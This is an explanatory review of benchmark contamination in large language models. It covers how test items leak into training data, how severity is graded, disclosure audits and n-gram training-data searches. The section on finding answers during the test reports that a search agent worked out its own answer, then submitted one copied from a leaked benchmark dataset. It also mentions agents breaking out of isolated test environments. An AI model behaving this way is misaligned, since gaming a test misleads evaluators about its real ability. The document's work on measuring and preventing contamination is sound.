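# Benchmark contamination in large language models: how it is measured and graded, and whether it can be removed

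## What benchmark contamination is and how it happens

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. Benchmark contamination occurs when a large language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) has had access to those questions, or to close equivalents, in a way that lets it score well without the ability being tested. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) illustrates this with two students who both score 92%, one by reasoning through every question and the other with prior access to the answer key. Their scores alone do not show which student had the key. Contamination is harder still to detect in a language model because outsiders usually cannot inspect the text it was trained on.

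### How developers build and test a model

Each question or task in a benchmark is called a test item, and its correct answer is called the label. For example, item 297 of MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programming exercises, asks for a function "to flatten a given nested list structure", which means turning a list that contains other lists into one plain list. The label is code that does this.

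Benchmark results are usually reported as accuracy, the proportion of items that the model gets right. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that accuracy can be read as a measure of how well the model does on these particular items or as an estimate of how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. Most people who consult a score want to know the second. Contamination can make that estimate too high, because a model that has already seen the items may do better on them without improving on similar questions.

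A model's training corpus is the text it learns from. Models read text as tokens, which are on average a little shorter than an English word, and a modern corpus contains trillions of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes two stages of training. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the model processes a vast amount of material from across the internet and gains general knowledge of language and the world. In post-training, developers refine the model by training it on smaller, more specialised datasets and rewarding it for good outputs, which teaches it to follow instructions and reason in steps.

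The training cutoff is the date after which the developers collected no more text. A question written after the cutoff cannot be in the corpus word for word, though an older equivalent may be. Angulo and colleagues observe that if a model's cutoff falls after the event a forecasting question asks about, the model can recall the outcome rather than predict it.

Researchers have not settled on one definition of contamination, as Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025) acknowledge in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*. Xu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models*, define it as exposure to benchmark data during training that "leads to distorted evaluation results". Angulo and colleagues also hold that prior access counts as contamination only when it lets a model reach its score by some means other than the claimed ability. Their definition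 covers access during the test as well as during training, which makes it more useful for current systems, many of which can search the web while they work.

### Routes into the training data

An item like the list-flattening exercise can end up in training data after researchers put its dataset online for others to run. Crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk, copy the dataset too, and developers build training corpora from the crawls. The answers tend to be copied with the questions. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a search engine for exact strings over 46 terabytes of internet text and looked up items from 24 benchmarks. Where they found a question word for word, in most cases the correct answer was there too. A match in a crawl does not prove that any particular model trained on the item, because developers filter crawls before they use them.

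People also discuss test questions. Programmers post solutions in forums and code repositories, teachers turn exercises into tutorials, and exam candidates trade past papers. Medical benchmarks built from real exams are especially exposed. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how preparation websites, forums, repositories and social platforms keep redistributing the same questions. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) reports that copies of new benchmarks quickly appear in repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets. The 2024 survey by Xu, Guan and colleagues notes that a developer can fairly easily filter out answers that match the test set, but that a tutorial explaining how to solve the problem is harder to filter out.

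A third route is through datasets compiled from other datasets. A researcher who wants practice problems for post-training may merge several public collections, and one of those may include problems reserved for testing. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-source models, lists this among three ways benchmark items can enter a corpus of its size. The other two are web pages that quote the items and synthetic data built from benchmark problems.

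Even careful developers have missed contamination by the third route. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 and found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, word for word in one of the post-training datasets. The Olmo team, which reports ZebraLogic scores for its models, has since corrected the error. Xu, Guan and colleagues had judged in 2024 that the risk was much lower in post-training because the datasets are small and the process is more controlled, but the ZebraLogic case suggests that such datasets still need checking.

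The fourth route is through training text written by another model. Developers now generate a good deal of training text with AI, partly to save human labour. They also train "student" models on the outputs of stronger "teacher" models, which is called distillation. If the model writing the text starts from a benchmark problem, or has absorbed one, it can produce a version with new names, numbers and wording. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that deleting the original questions does not remove such material, and that paraphrases, solution fragments, discussion records and synthetic data may all still point towards the right answer.

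Spiesberger and colleagues call a training example an exact duplicate if it contains a test item verbatim, apart from formatting, and a semantic duplicate if the wording differs but learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. One of their semantic duplicates matches the list-flattening exercise. The MBPP solution works through the list with a stack, which returns the most recently added entry first. The text in Olmo 3's corpus describes its input as a list "that may contain other lists" and uses a recursive function, which calls itself on each inner list. The two programs do the same job but share little wording. Flattening a list is a stock exercise that many people would write up independently, so the text in the corpus need not have been copied, but its effect on the test score is the same either way.

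Keeping a test set secret does not prevent leakage of the material its questions were written from. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private clinical genomics benchmark with questions based on published case reports. Those reports are in web crawls, so a model can recall the relevant association without having seen the question. *Gaperon* (2025), which documents a set of French and English models, raises a similar suspicion about WikiHow, a site of how-to articles. Models probably see different amounts of WikiHow in training, depending on how their developers select data.

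### Finding the answer during the test

A model can also find the answer during the test, even if it never saw it in training. Many models now run as agents, which can use tools such as a web browser or a command line over many steps. An agent that searches for help with a test item may find the benchmark itself. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three search agents from the company Perplexity on three benchmarks. For about 3% of questions, the agents found a copy of the dataset, with answers, on the hosting platform Hugging Face. In one logged case, the agent worked out its own answer, compared it with the one in the dataset and submitted the dataset's.

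Angulo and colleagues call it acquired contamination when an agent finds benchmark material on the web during a test. Wang and colleagues grade it by whether the agent finds web addresses that only point to the benchmark, pages that contain the question or its source passage, or pages that give both the question and the answer. In their tests, an agent could retrieve answers for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older medical benchmark.

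Other evaluators have found far less. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported successful solutions of this sort in 0.3% of logs on one cybersecurity benchmark and 0.1% on one coding benchmark, and they treat both figures as lower bounds. The gap is not surprising, because an agent doing web research on exam questions that have circulated for years has many more chances to come across an answer than one repairing software.

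Measures that protect training data do not help against acquired contamination. CAISI separates it from training-data contamination because it can occur even when a benchmark is newer than the model and could not have been in its training corpus. Benchmark developers also cannot certify that a benchmark is free of acquired contamination, because that depends on what a given model could and did access in a given run.

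### Exposure and score inflation

Exposure means that a model has encountered a test item or an equivalent of it. Score inflation is the part of a score that exposure caused. Much of the confusion about contamination comes from treating evidence of exposure as a measurement of score inflation.

Take a benchmark of 1,000 items, of which 300 were in the training corpus. The model gets 60% of the 700 unexposed items right (420 items) and 80% of the 300 exposed items right (240 items). The reported score is 660 out of 1,000, or 66%. It is tempting to say that the true score is 60% and the inflation 6 points, but that follows only if the two groups of items are equally hard. What matters is how the model would have done on the exposed items had it never met them:

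inflation = share of items exposed × (actual accuracy on exposed items − accuracy on those items without exposure)

The share here is 0.3 and the actual accuracy is 80%. The last quantity is unknown, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Accuracy on the 300 exposed items without exposure | Score without exposure | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (harder than the rest) | 57% | 9 points |
| 60% (equally hard) | 60% | 6 points |
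| 70% (easier) | 63% | 3 points |
| 80% (much easier) | 66% | none |

There are good reasons to doubt that the groups are equally hard, and a difference in difficulty could bias the comparison in either direction. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, were more likely to have a semantic duplicate in the training data, which would make a simple comparison overstate inflation. Wang and colleagues say they assume comparable difficulty, yet on MedQA, another medical benchmark, their agent scored 88.0% on questions where its searches turned up suspicious web addresses and 92.8% on the rest. Harder questions probably take more searching, which turns up more of these pages. If so, the comparison understates inflation.

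A model can also see many of a benchmark's questions in training without scoring visibly higher on them. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists 1,080 questions from MKSAP, a self-assessment programme for physicians, and 18.52% of them appeared in the training data. GPT-4 scored 73.00% on those and 75.11% on the others. Cheng and colleagues cite work that would not count such a case as contamination, on the ground that overlap distorts nothing if it doesn't improve scores. The MKSAP figures are consistent with exposure having had no effect, but they do not establish it, because the exposed questions may have been harder.

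A better check is to change the exposure while keeping the same items. This is difficult with training data, because it requires retraining a model, but easy with web search. Han and colleagues took the questions for which their agents had found the answers on Hugging Face, blocked that site and ran the same questions again. Accuracy fell by about 15%, so the ease of the questions could not fully explain the agents' earlier results. On GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, the agents had been no more accurate on the exposed items than on the others, but the rerun still revealed an effect for one of the three agents.

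### The claim that full removal is impracticable

In their 2024 survey, Xu, Guan and colleagues call it "impracticable" to fully remove the risks of contamination, and in their conclusion they call it "nearly impossible". Their claim is about complete removal, so it leaves open how much contamination would remain after a serious effort and how much that remainder would change a score.

Xu, Guan and colleagues give two reasons, the first of which is the scale of pre-training. Language models owe their abilities to very large amounts of text, which, according to their survey, invariably include information relevant to benchmarks. Filtering the corpus and rewriting the benchmark both reduce the risk, but they are not enough to deal with material that shares a benchmark's topic or source, or that describes the benchmark without reproducing it. (These are the two mildest of the survey's four levels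 of severity.) They expect that any technique able to deal with such material would need a prohibitive amount of computing power. Whether they are right depends on what filters can find among trillions of tokens, and how much computing power that would take.

The second reason is the spread of AI-generated content. Models trained on large, opaque corpora now write much of the new text that people publish, and later models train on that text. With each round, the wording of benchmark information can change further while its substance stays the same. Xu, Guan and colleagues argue that this makes contamination more serious and harder for a human reader to recognise. The relevant evidence is how common paraphrased and AI-written copies of test items are, and how much they raise scores.

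## How the severity of contamination is graded

In their 2024 survey, Xu, Guan and colleagues grade contamination by how much of a benchmark a model was exposed to in training. Their scale has four levels, which the table lists from mildest to most severe. The comparisons with a student come from *DCR* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which turned the scale into a measurement.

| Level | What the training text contained | What a student would have before the exam |
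|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Material on the same topic, from the same source or derived from the benchmark, such as a tutorial on solving a coding problem | The exam questions in different words |
| Information | Facts about the benchmark, such as its metadata or how often each label is correct | A tip that over 60% of the answers are option C |
| Data | The test questions without their labels | The exam questions |
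| Label | The test questions with their labels | The exam questions and the answer key |

The information level is the least obvious of the four. Suppose a research paper in the training corpus mentions that 70% of the items in ArSen, an Arabic sentiment benchmark, are neutral. A model that recognises the dataset may then lean towards answering "neutral", and its score will partly reflect what it learned from the paper.

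Xu, Guan and colleagues hold that contamination becomes more severe, but easier to detect and prevent, as it approaches the label level, where a model has seen questions with their answers. The model can memorise these, but a search for matching text will find them in the corpus far more easily than it finds a tutorial. If this ranking is right, the contamination that escapes a filter is mostly the least harmful kind, so even if full removal is impracticable, what remains would do little harm.

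The ranking is part of the survey's definitions and is not based on measurements of how much each level inflates scores. Researchers can test it by planting labelled and unlabelled items in training data. Xu, Yan and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the survey, later called the mildest level "subtler and equally harmful" in *SSA* (2025), a paper on fake-news detection. The semantic level is hard to rank partly because it covers very different things, from news articles on the same topic as a benchmark to close paraphrases of test items, which may help a model about as much as the original items.

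### Turning the levels into a number

The DCR framework (short for Data Contamination Risk) begins with formal definitions. Let *d* be a piece of training text, *b* a test item and *i* a fact about the benchmark. Exposure exists at each level when a similarity score reaches a threshold, θ:

- L1, semantic: similarity in meaning between *d* and *b* ≥ θ₁
- L2, information: similarity in content between *d* and *i* ≥ θ₂
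- L3, data: similarity between *d* and the unlabelled item *b* ≥ θ₃
- L4, label: similarity between *d* and *b* ≥ θ₄, and the two labels match

Xu, Yan and colleagues give no values for the thresholds and do not specify how to compute the similarities. Nobody outside the developer could apply the definitions to most models anyway, because their training text is unpublished. An evaluator instead questions the model, writing 20 prompts for each level and judging, yes or no, whether each response shows exposure. The level's score is the proportion of yes judgements.

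LIAR2 is a benchmark of political statements that a model must sort into six grades of truthfulness. An information-level prompt for this benchmark asks how many items are in each part of the dataset. Data- and label-level prompts give half an item and ask the model to complete it. Semantic-level prompts are much looser. One asks whether Trump is or was President of the United States, and familiarity with the subject counts as a sign of contamination. A well-informed model could therefore be flagged as contaminated without having been trained on anything resembling a test item.

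Fuzzy logic, a method for reasoning with categories that have blurred edges, then combines the four scores. A score can belong partly to "low", "medium" or "high", and five rules translate these categories into a degree of risk:

| Condition | Risk |
|---|---|
| All four scores are low | Negligible |
| Semantic score is medium, or information score is low | Minor |
| The scores are medium on average | Moderate |
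| Semantic or information score is high | Significant |
| Data or label score is high | Severe |

Each rule counts in proportion to how well its condition fits, and the system reduces the combined result to a DCR factor between 0 and 1. The adjustment to accuracy is then a single multiplication:

adjusted accuracy = accuracy × (1 − DCR factor)

The researchers took the version of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models, with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and trained it further on material from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems. Its contamination scores were 0.70 at the semantic level, 0.13 at the information level, 0.50 at the data level and 0.28 at the label level. A semantic score of 0.70 is "high" to a degree of about 0.67, so the "significant" rule applies at that strength. An information score of 0.13 is "low" to a degree of 0.85, so the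 "minor" rule also applies. The "severe" rule does not apply because neither the data score nor the label score reaches "high". The resulting factor is 0.4913, roughly midway between minor and significant, and it lowers the model's accuracy score from 74.21% to 37.75%.

When the researchers set the data-level score in this example to zero, the factor barely moved, from 0.4913 to 0.4907. They present this as robustness, but it could equally count as a weakness, since the material they had planted was data-level. Every published factor is also either zero or above 20%, so a model that loses any of its score loses more than a fifth of it.

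To validate the framework, Xu, Yan and colleagues trained copies of nine models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on material planted for each level of contamination. They used GSM8K, LIAR2 and SST-2, which tests whether a model can tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Including the originals, they had 117 model variants. The adjusted scores were off by an average of 3.44 percentage points on SST-2, 3.74 on LIAR2 and 2.76 on GSM8K.

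Those errors are smaller than they would be against a true clean score. The researchers compared each adjusted score with the *adjusted* score of the same model before planting, which was often far below what the model had actually achieved. Two models on SST-2 show the effect:

| Model | State | Accuracy | DCR factor | Adjusted accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructLM, 1.3 billion parameters | Before planting | 29.17% | 0% | 29.17% | |
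| | After label-level planting | 94.86% | 55.15% | 42.54% | 13.37 points |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | Before planting | 95.83% | 68.28% | 30.40% | |
| | After label-level planting | 98.32% | 71.38% | 28.14% | 2.26 points |

InstructLM's developers trained it on a public, filtered corpus, and its factor was zero at the start, so its starting score is the closest score here to a clean baseline. The adjustment missed it by 13 points. For Qwen2.5 the error is only about 2 points, but the target is an adjusted score of 30% on a task with two possible answers, where random guessing would score about 50%. It is hard to believe the model would have scored that low without exposure. Xu, Yan and colleagues caution that the adjusted score does not accurately represent a model's performance with contamination removed.

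They also report that the factor and accuracy rise together, with correlations of 0.92 on SST-2, 0.66 on LIAR2 and 0.86 on GSM8K, and take this as evidence that the factor tracks inflation. But larger models contain more knowledge and score higher, and the semantic-level prompts count knowledge as exposure, so some correlation would appear even if nothing had leaked.

The experiment also does not settle whether labels do more harm than questions alone. The researchers tested the data level by planting the benchmark's training set, a separate batch of examples, although their own definitions put training sets at the information level. This raised the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructLM's score on GSM8K from 4.94% to 13.65%, while planting the test items with their answers raised it only to 12.13%. The training set has about 7,470 problems and the test set 1,320, and the researchers suspect the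 small models gained from the greater variety. Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion or more parameters gained more from the test items.

### Sorting by how the test data was altered

*A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) classifies contamination by how the test data changed on its way into the corpus, without ranking the types by severity. Some changes affect the dataset as a whole, as when only some of the items are included or the items are scattered through the corpus instead of sitting together in one file. Others affect single items, which may be missing a part (masking), be worded differently (noising) or contain added material (augmenting).

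Palavalli and colleagues' taxonomy is useful to people who build detectors. They point out that most detection methods look for a complete test set in one place. The methods best able to find altered copies need access to the training data and a lot of computing power. An item's position in the taxonomy therefore indicates which detection methods are likely to miss it.

They also define contamination more narrowly than Xu, Guan and colleagues do, excluding test questions without labels and a model's prior understanding of the task. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) does count unlabelled questions. It divides contamination into two kinds, exposure to the input alone and exposure to the input with its label.

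### Sorting by the safeguard that fails

Angulo and colleagues (August 2026) designed their scheme for someone who is about to publish a score and needs to know which threats remain after the precautions already taken. The scheme separates information the model received in training from information it received during the test. It then classifies the training information by whether it was about the item itself, the source used to write the item, the event that later settled the answer, or the general kind of problem the item belongs to.

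| Type | What reaches the model | What guards against it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, in any form | Keeping the test set private; filtering items out of training data |
| Derivative | The source document behind the item | Tracking sources; writing items that draw on several sources at once |
| Temporal | The outcome the item asks about | Asking only about matters unresolved at the training cutoff |
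| Distributional | The pattern or template of the item | Changing names and numbers, or generating fresh items |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test | Isolating the model; reviewing its logs |

According to Angulo and colleagues, a private test set closes only the first of these routes. The derivative route stays open, as in their example of the private genomics benchmark. A benchmark author might also check that every source predates the outcome, and still test a model that was trained on text written after it. Writing new questions after the cutoff removes that problem, but a new question can still follow an old template. Models that do well on newly written word problems often fail when someone renames the people in them, changes the numbers or adds an irrelevant clause.

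None of these precautions controls what an agent does during the test. Angulo and colleagues distinguish between answers left in the test environment (such as a fix in a software repository's history), answers on the open web, and answers that an agent reaches by breaking out of its isolated environment. Their claim about private test sets is slightly too strong for web search, because an agent cannot download an answer key that nobody has put online. But it can still find the source documents or an answer left in the test environment.

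### The disclosure audit

Angulo and colleagues then checked how much developers and evaluators disclose, and whether outsiders could apply the scheme consistently. They fixed the design and decision rules in advance. They sampled 41 documents: 12 system cards (the documents that developers publish about their models), 20 benchmark papers and 9 reports by third-party evaluators. Two coders who had not helped design the scheme worked independently, using a written manual. For each document, they took the first capability score in the main text and coded eight items, five of which were the contamination types. A code of 2 meant the document reported the item fully, 1 meant it mentioned the item without enough detail, and 0 meant it did not mention the item. The coders could also mark an item as not applicable.

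The usual statistic for this kind of agreement is kappa. Two people who assign codes at random will sometimes match, and kappa discounts those matches. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the general form:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The audit used a weighted version, which counts scores of 2 and 0 as a bigger disagreement than scores of 2 and 1. Averaged over the eight items, the coders' weighted agreement was 0.759 and chance alone would have produced 0.693, which gives a kappa of about 0.21.

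Angulo and colleagues calculated the coders' agreement on 29 documents, leaving out exclusions and the pilot documents used for practice. The disclosure figures cover 38 documents. AC2 is a related statistic that is more reliable when nearly all the codes are the same, and the researchers had set a minimum of 0.6 for it.

| What the coders looked for | Identical codes | Kappa | AC2 | Fully reported | Mentioned at all |
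|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 69% | 0.33 | 0.68 | 5% | 21% |
| Derivative | 79% | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0% | 11% |
| Temporal | 83% | 0.31 | 0.88 | 8% | 16% |
| Distributional | 79% | 0.00 | 0.77 | 8% | 11% |
| Acquired | 55% | 0.24 | 0.50 | 5% | 38% |
| Scores for subgroups of items | 45% | 0.18 | 0.43 | 39% | 58% |
| Test set-up and number of attempts | 48% | 0.10 | 0.63 | 13% | 92% |
| Whether others can regenerate the items | 59% | 0.35 | 0.69 | 11% | 50% |

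Only 5% of the documents fully addressed direct contamination, the type that researchers have studied longest, and none addressed all five types. No system card fully reported a control for any of them. Developers may decontaminate more often than these figures suggest, because the coders looked at one score per document, ignored controls that applied only to other benchmarks, and gave a 1 to a bare assurance that the data was clean. The figure for acquired contamination is especially uncertain. It covers the 21 documents where the model had some access to outside information, and rests on a single report. One of the study's authors settled the coders' disputes, and the rate could have been anywhere from 0% to 45% depending on how they were settled.

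Per-item kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35. Landis and Koch's scale labels values up to 0.20 "slight" and values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", though *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of agreement among clinicians that uses the scale, describes these categories as arbitrary. Angulo and colleagues preferred to compare the coders with themselves. One of the two coders recoded five documents without seeing the earlier codes and reached a kappa of 0.84, so a single reader can be fairly consistent even when agreement between two readers is low.

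The kappa values of zero for derivative and distributional contamination do not indicate much disagreement. Almost every document scored 0 on both items, so chance alone predicts very high agreement and kappa has little room to rise above zero. The coders agreed that the information was absent, but this does not show whether they would recognise it if it were present. For acquired contamination, AC2 is also low, so the disagreement is real. Ten of the 18 remaining disputes were about whether the item applied at all, and the coders still disagreed after both received an identically worded clarification.

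This is a problem for anyone who wants to grade published reports with the current manual. It is weaker evidence against the five types themselves, because the coders judged what documents disclosed and never had to sort known cases of contamination into types. The study also had only one pair of coders, so it cannot fully determine whether they disagreed because the manual was unclear or because they read differently. DCR has been examined less on this point. Its authors made the yes-or-no judgements themselves, and they report how often language models matched those judgements (68% to 92% of the time, depending on the model and its settings) but not how often a second person would.

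### One problem under each scheme

Suppose a benchmark contains this problem: "A tank holds 240 litres of water and drains at 12 litres a minute. After how many minutes is it a quarter full?" The label is 15. The table shows how each scheme would treat four kinds of text in a training corpus.

| Text in the corpus | Four levels | Palavalli and colleagues | Angulo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
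| The problem without its answer | Data | Not contamination | Direct |
| The problem with its answer | Label | Contamination, by selection of one item | Direct |
| A French translation with the answer | Semantic, on the usual reading | Contamination, by noising | Direct |
| A tutorial on drainage-rate problems | Semantic | Not contamination | Distributional at most |

The schemes agree only that posting the problem with its answer is the most straightforward kind of contamination. Posting the problem without its answer is the second most severe case on the four-level scale, but Palavalli and colleagues do not count it as contamination. Which view is better probably depends on the task. A capable model can work out the answer to the tank problem from the question, so leaving the answer out does little to protect the benchmark, whereas a question about an obscure fact does not reveal its answer.

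The translation shows a weakness in the four levels. It contains everything a bilingual model needs, including the answer, yet it ranks below the English question alone because its wording differs. DCR's definitions could also place it at the label level, since the labels match, if the similarity measure worked across languages, but DCR gives no measure or threshold, so there is no way to tell. Angulo and colleagues avoid this problem by asking whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. For the translation it would have, so it counts as direct contamination. However, their direct type treats a verbatim copy and a loose paraphrase alike, although a filter is far more likely to catch the copy.

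It is unclear whether the tutorial counts as learning or contamination. Xu, Guan and colleagues name tutorials as a contamination risk, while Palavalli and colleagues would regard this one as legitimate preparation. For Angulo and colleagues, it depends on what the benchmark claims to measure. They would have the evaluator change the names and numbers in the problems and compare the scores on the two versions. If the model still solves an altered problem, such as one about a 350-litre tank draining at 7 litres a minute, it has probably learned the method, which is legitimate if the benchmark tests arithmetic.

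None of these schemes accounts for how many copies of an item were in a model's training data, or how late in training they appeared. The tank problem would be at the label level, and would count as direct contamination, whether it appeared in one forum post early in pre-training or in fifty copies in the last batch of post-training data. DCR may pick up some of this difference indirectly, because a model can more easily complete a text that was repeated many times in its training data, but its score cannot separate repetition from the kind of exposure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, comes closest to grading repetition. It lists repeated public discussion as a separate level alongside exact and paraphrased overlap, but attaches no count. Xu, Guan and colleagues cite experiments in which the number of duplicates and the size of the model affected how far it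 memorised and exploited test data, but their four levels include neither factor.

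## Studies that search the training data for test items

The most direct way to establish that a model was exposed to test items is to search its training corpus for them. Web pages rarely reproduce a question exactly, so researchers usually look for shared runs of words. Most published audits of training data count the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) that a test item shares with the corpus.

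### How n-gram matching works

The tank problem from earlier reads, "A tank holds 240 litres of water and drains at 12 litres a minute. After how many minutes is it a quarter full?" Searching the training data for it takes five steps.

1. Normalise the text. The program puts the item and the corpus into lower case and strips out punctuation, so that formatting does not hide a match. The tank problem becomes a string of 23 words.
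2. Split it into n-grams. A window of n words slides along the string one word at a time, which gives 23 − n + 1 n-grams. If n is 8 there are 16, starting with "a tank holds 240 litres of water and".
3. Build an index, which works like the index of a book. Some programs index the benchmark and run the corpus past it once. Others index the corpus, which takes far more storage but lets people look up new benchmarks later.
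4. Look up each n-gram and record which ones occur in both places.
5. Apply a threshold. A strict researcher may flag the item after a single match, while another may require matches to cover most of it.

The choice of n greatly affects what a search finds. The table shows how many of the tank problem's n-grams it would find in five texts.

| Text in the corpus | Longest shared run | 3-grams (of 21) | 8-grams (of 16) | 13-grams (of 11) |
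|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 23 words | 21 | 16 | 11 |
| "After how many minutes is it safe to drain the pasta?" | 6 words | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| A copy with "oil" for "water" and "will it be" for "is it" | 11 words | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| A copy with 350 litres and 7 litres a minute | 12 words | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| A French translation | 2 words | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When n is 3, a sentence about pasta matches the tank problem. When n is 13, changing the wording in two places is enough to hide a copy. Setting n to 8 works better here, but the copy with new numbers shares more 8-grams with the original than the copy about oil does, even though only the oil version has the same answer. N-gram matching measures shared wording, which is a rough guide to how much a text would help a model answer the question.

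Common phrases can still cause false alarms at n = 8. *SRPO* (2026), which presents a method for training models to reason, searched a training set for 8-grams from seven benchmarks. It found three matches, all in the MATH-500 benchmark and all stock phrases such as "find the value of x such that". Other papers try to screen out such phrases. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which presents an open training corpus, dropped common words like "the" before forming 13-grams and filtered out standard exam instructions. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on small models for robots and other devices, describes a search that uses 5-grams but gives more weight to rare ones.

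The threshold matters as much as n, and a contamination rate means little unless both are reported. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) tested a single definition of contamination at a range of settings. The share of training data flagged ranged from 0.61% (n of 24, threshold of 90%) to 76.38% (n of 6, threshold of 70%), depending on the benchmark and the settings.

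### The GPT-3 and Llama 2 audits

OpenAI meant to delete test items from GPT-3's training data before training the model. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) report in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that a bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books. They found the bug after training the model and judged retraining too expensive, so they measured the remaining overlap instead.

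For ordinary tasks, Brown and colleagues set n between 8 and 13 words, depending on how short a benchmark's items were, and counted an item as "dirty" if it shared at least one n-gram with the corpus. They then compared GPT-3's score on the whole benchmark with its score on the clean items. A quarter of the benchmarks had more than half their items flagged, yet most scores barely changed. They concluded that either the method had flagged far too many items or exposure had little effect.

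In some cases the search clearly flagged too much. DROP is a reading benchmark that gives the model a passage and asks questions about it, and the search flagged 93% of its items. Every matching document contained the passage, which the model sees during the test anyway, but not the questions or answers. GPT-3 scored 29.5 on the clean items and 36.5 overall, probably because the few clean items differed from the rest rather than because contamination inflated the overall score. On QuAC, another reading benchmark, the clean score was higher (54.1 against 44.3), but only 38 of the 7,353 items were clean.

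PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, was harder to judge. The search flagged 29% of its items, and GPT-3 scored 79.3% on the clean ones, compared with 82.3% overall. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop. Brown and colleagues therefore suspected that the flagged items were simply easier, but they could not prove it, so they marked the result with an asterisk.

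In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers replaced the earlier yes-or-no flag with a percentage. They counted a token as contaminated if it fell within a run of more than 10 tokens that matched the training data. The run could contain up to four mismatched tokens, but none in its first ten. They then graded each item by its share of contaminated tokens, labeling items below 20% clean and those at 80% or above dirty. Searching the whole corpus took about seven hours on an estimated 1,500 processor cores.

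They also set a stricter test for an effect on scores. The cleanest items had to score clearly below average and the dirtiest clearly above it, and the remaining items in each comparison had to score clearly on the opposite side of the average. Only two sets of items met this test: HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the most plausible continuation of a text, and the humanities part of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.

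| Benchmark | Llama 2 model | All items | Clean items | Dirty items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 7 billion parameters | 73.4% | 70.5% | 83.7% |
| | 70 billion parameters | 82.5% | 80.0% | 92.2% |
| MMLU humanities | 7 billion parameters | 42.9% | 40.8% | 56.9% |
| | 70 billion parameters | 65.3% | 62.2% | 85.8% |

The researchers say the larger model appears to have benefited more from contamination. That fits the MMLU results, where the gap between dirty and clean items is 24 points for the larger model and 16 for the smaller, but on HellaSwag the gap is slightly wider for the smaller model. Even where the gap is large, the overall score is only about 2 to 3 points above the clean score, because most items were clean.

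### ConTAM and the Estimated Performance Gain

In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) suspected that audits like these had found small effects because they flagged the wrong items. With their method, ConTAM (Contamination Threshold Analysis Method), they assess a way of flagging items by how much the flagged items appear to raise the score.

They compared four metrics, three of them adapted from earlier audits by OpenAI, Google and Meta. Each gives an item a contamination score between 0 and 1. To see how the metrics differ, suppose one web page contains the first eight words of the tank problem and an unrelated page contains the last eight. In the table, each word is a token and n is 8.

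| Metric | What it measures | Score for the tank problem |
|---|---|---|
| Token-match | Share of the item's tokens that lie in any matching n-gram | 0.70 |
| N-gram-match | Share of the item's n-grams that match | 0.13 |
| Token-extend | As token-match, but a match may continue past a few mismatched tokens | 0.70 |
| Longest-match | Share of the item's tokens in the single longest match | 0.35 |

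Longest-match is the new one. It keeps an item from scoring highly merely because scraps of it occur in unrelated places.

Once a threshold has divided the items into clean and contaminated, the Estimated Performance Gain (EPG) is a subtraction:

EPG = score on all items − score on clean items

In the first section's example of a 1,000-item benchmark, the model scored 66% overall and 60% on the unexposed items, so the EPG would be 6 points. To check that a gain is larger than chance would produce, Singh and colleagues divide it by the standard error, which shrinks as the number of clean items grows. The standard error in the example is about 1.8 points, which gives a z-score of about 3.4, above the usual cut-off of about 2. They choose the threshold with the highest z-score for each model and benchmark.

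The study tested four Llama 1 models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and three Pythia models, with 1.4 to 12 billion, on 13 benchmarks. Most of the researchers worked at Meta during the study, and they were able to search the Llama 1 corpus. Pythia's training corpus, the Pile, is public. Longest-match gave a significant EPG for 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark. Each of the other metrics did so for between 33 and 37, and none of them detected an effect on GSM8K, MBPP or MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

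Singh and colleagues also found that earlier audits had probably set n too high. On PIQA, 33.8% of items had a contamination score above zero when n was 10, and 67.9% did when n was 8. The extra items found at n = 8 also appeared to raise the largest Llama model's score. Ignoring n-grams that occurred only once in the corpus also made the search miss items. Allowing mismatched tokens made almost no difference, because the ranking of items barely changed.

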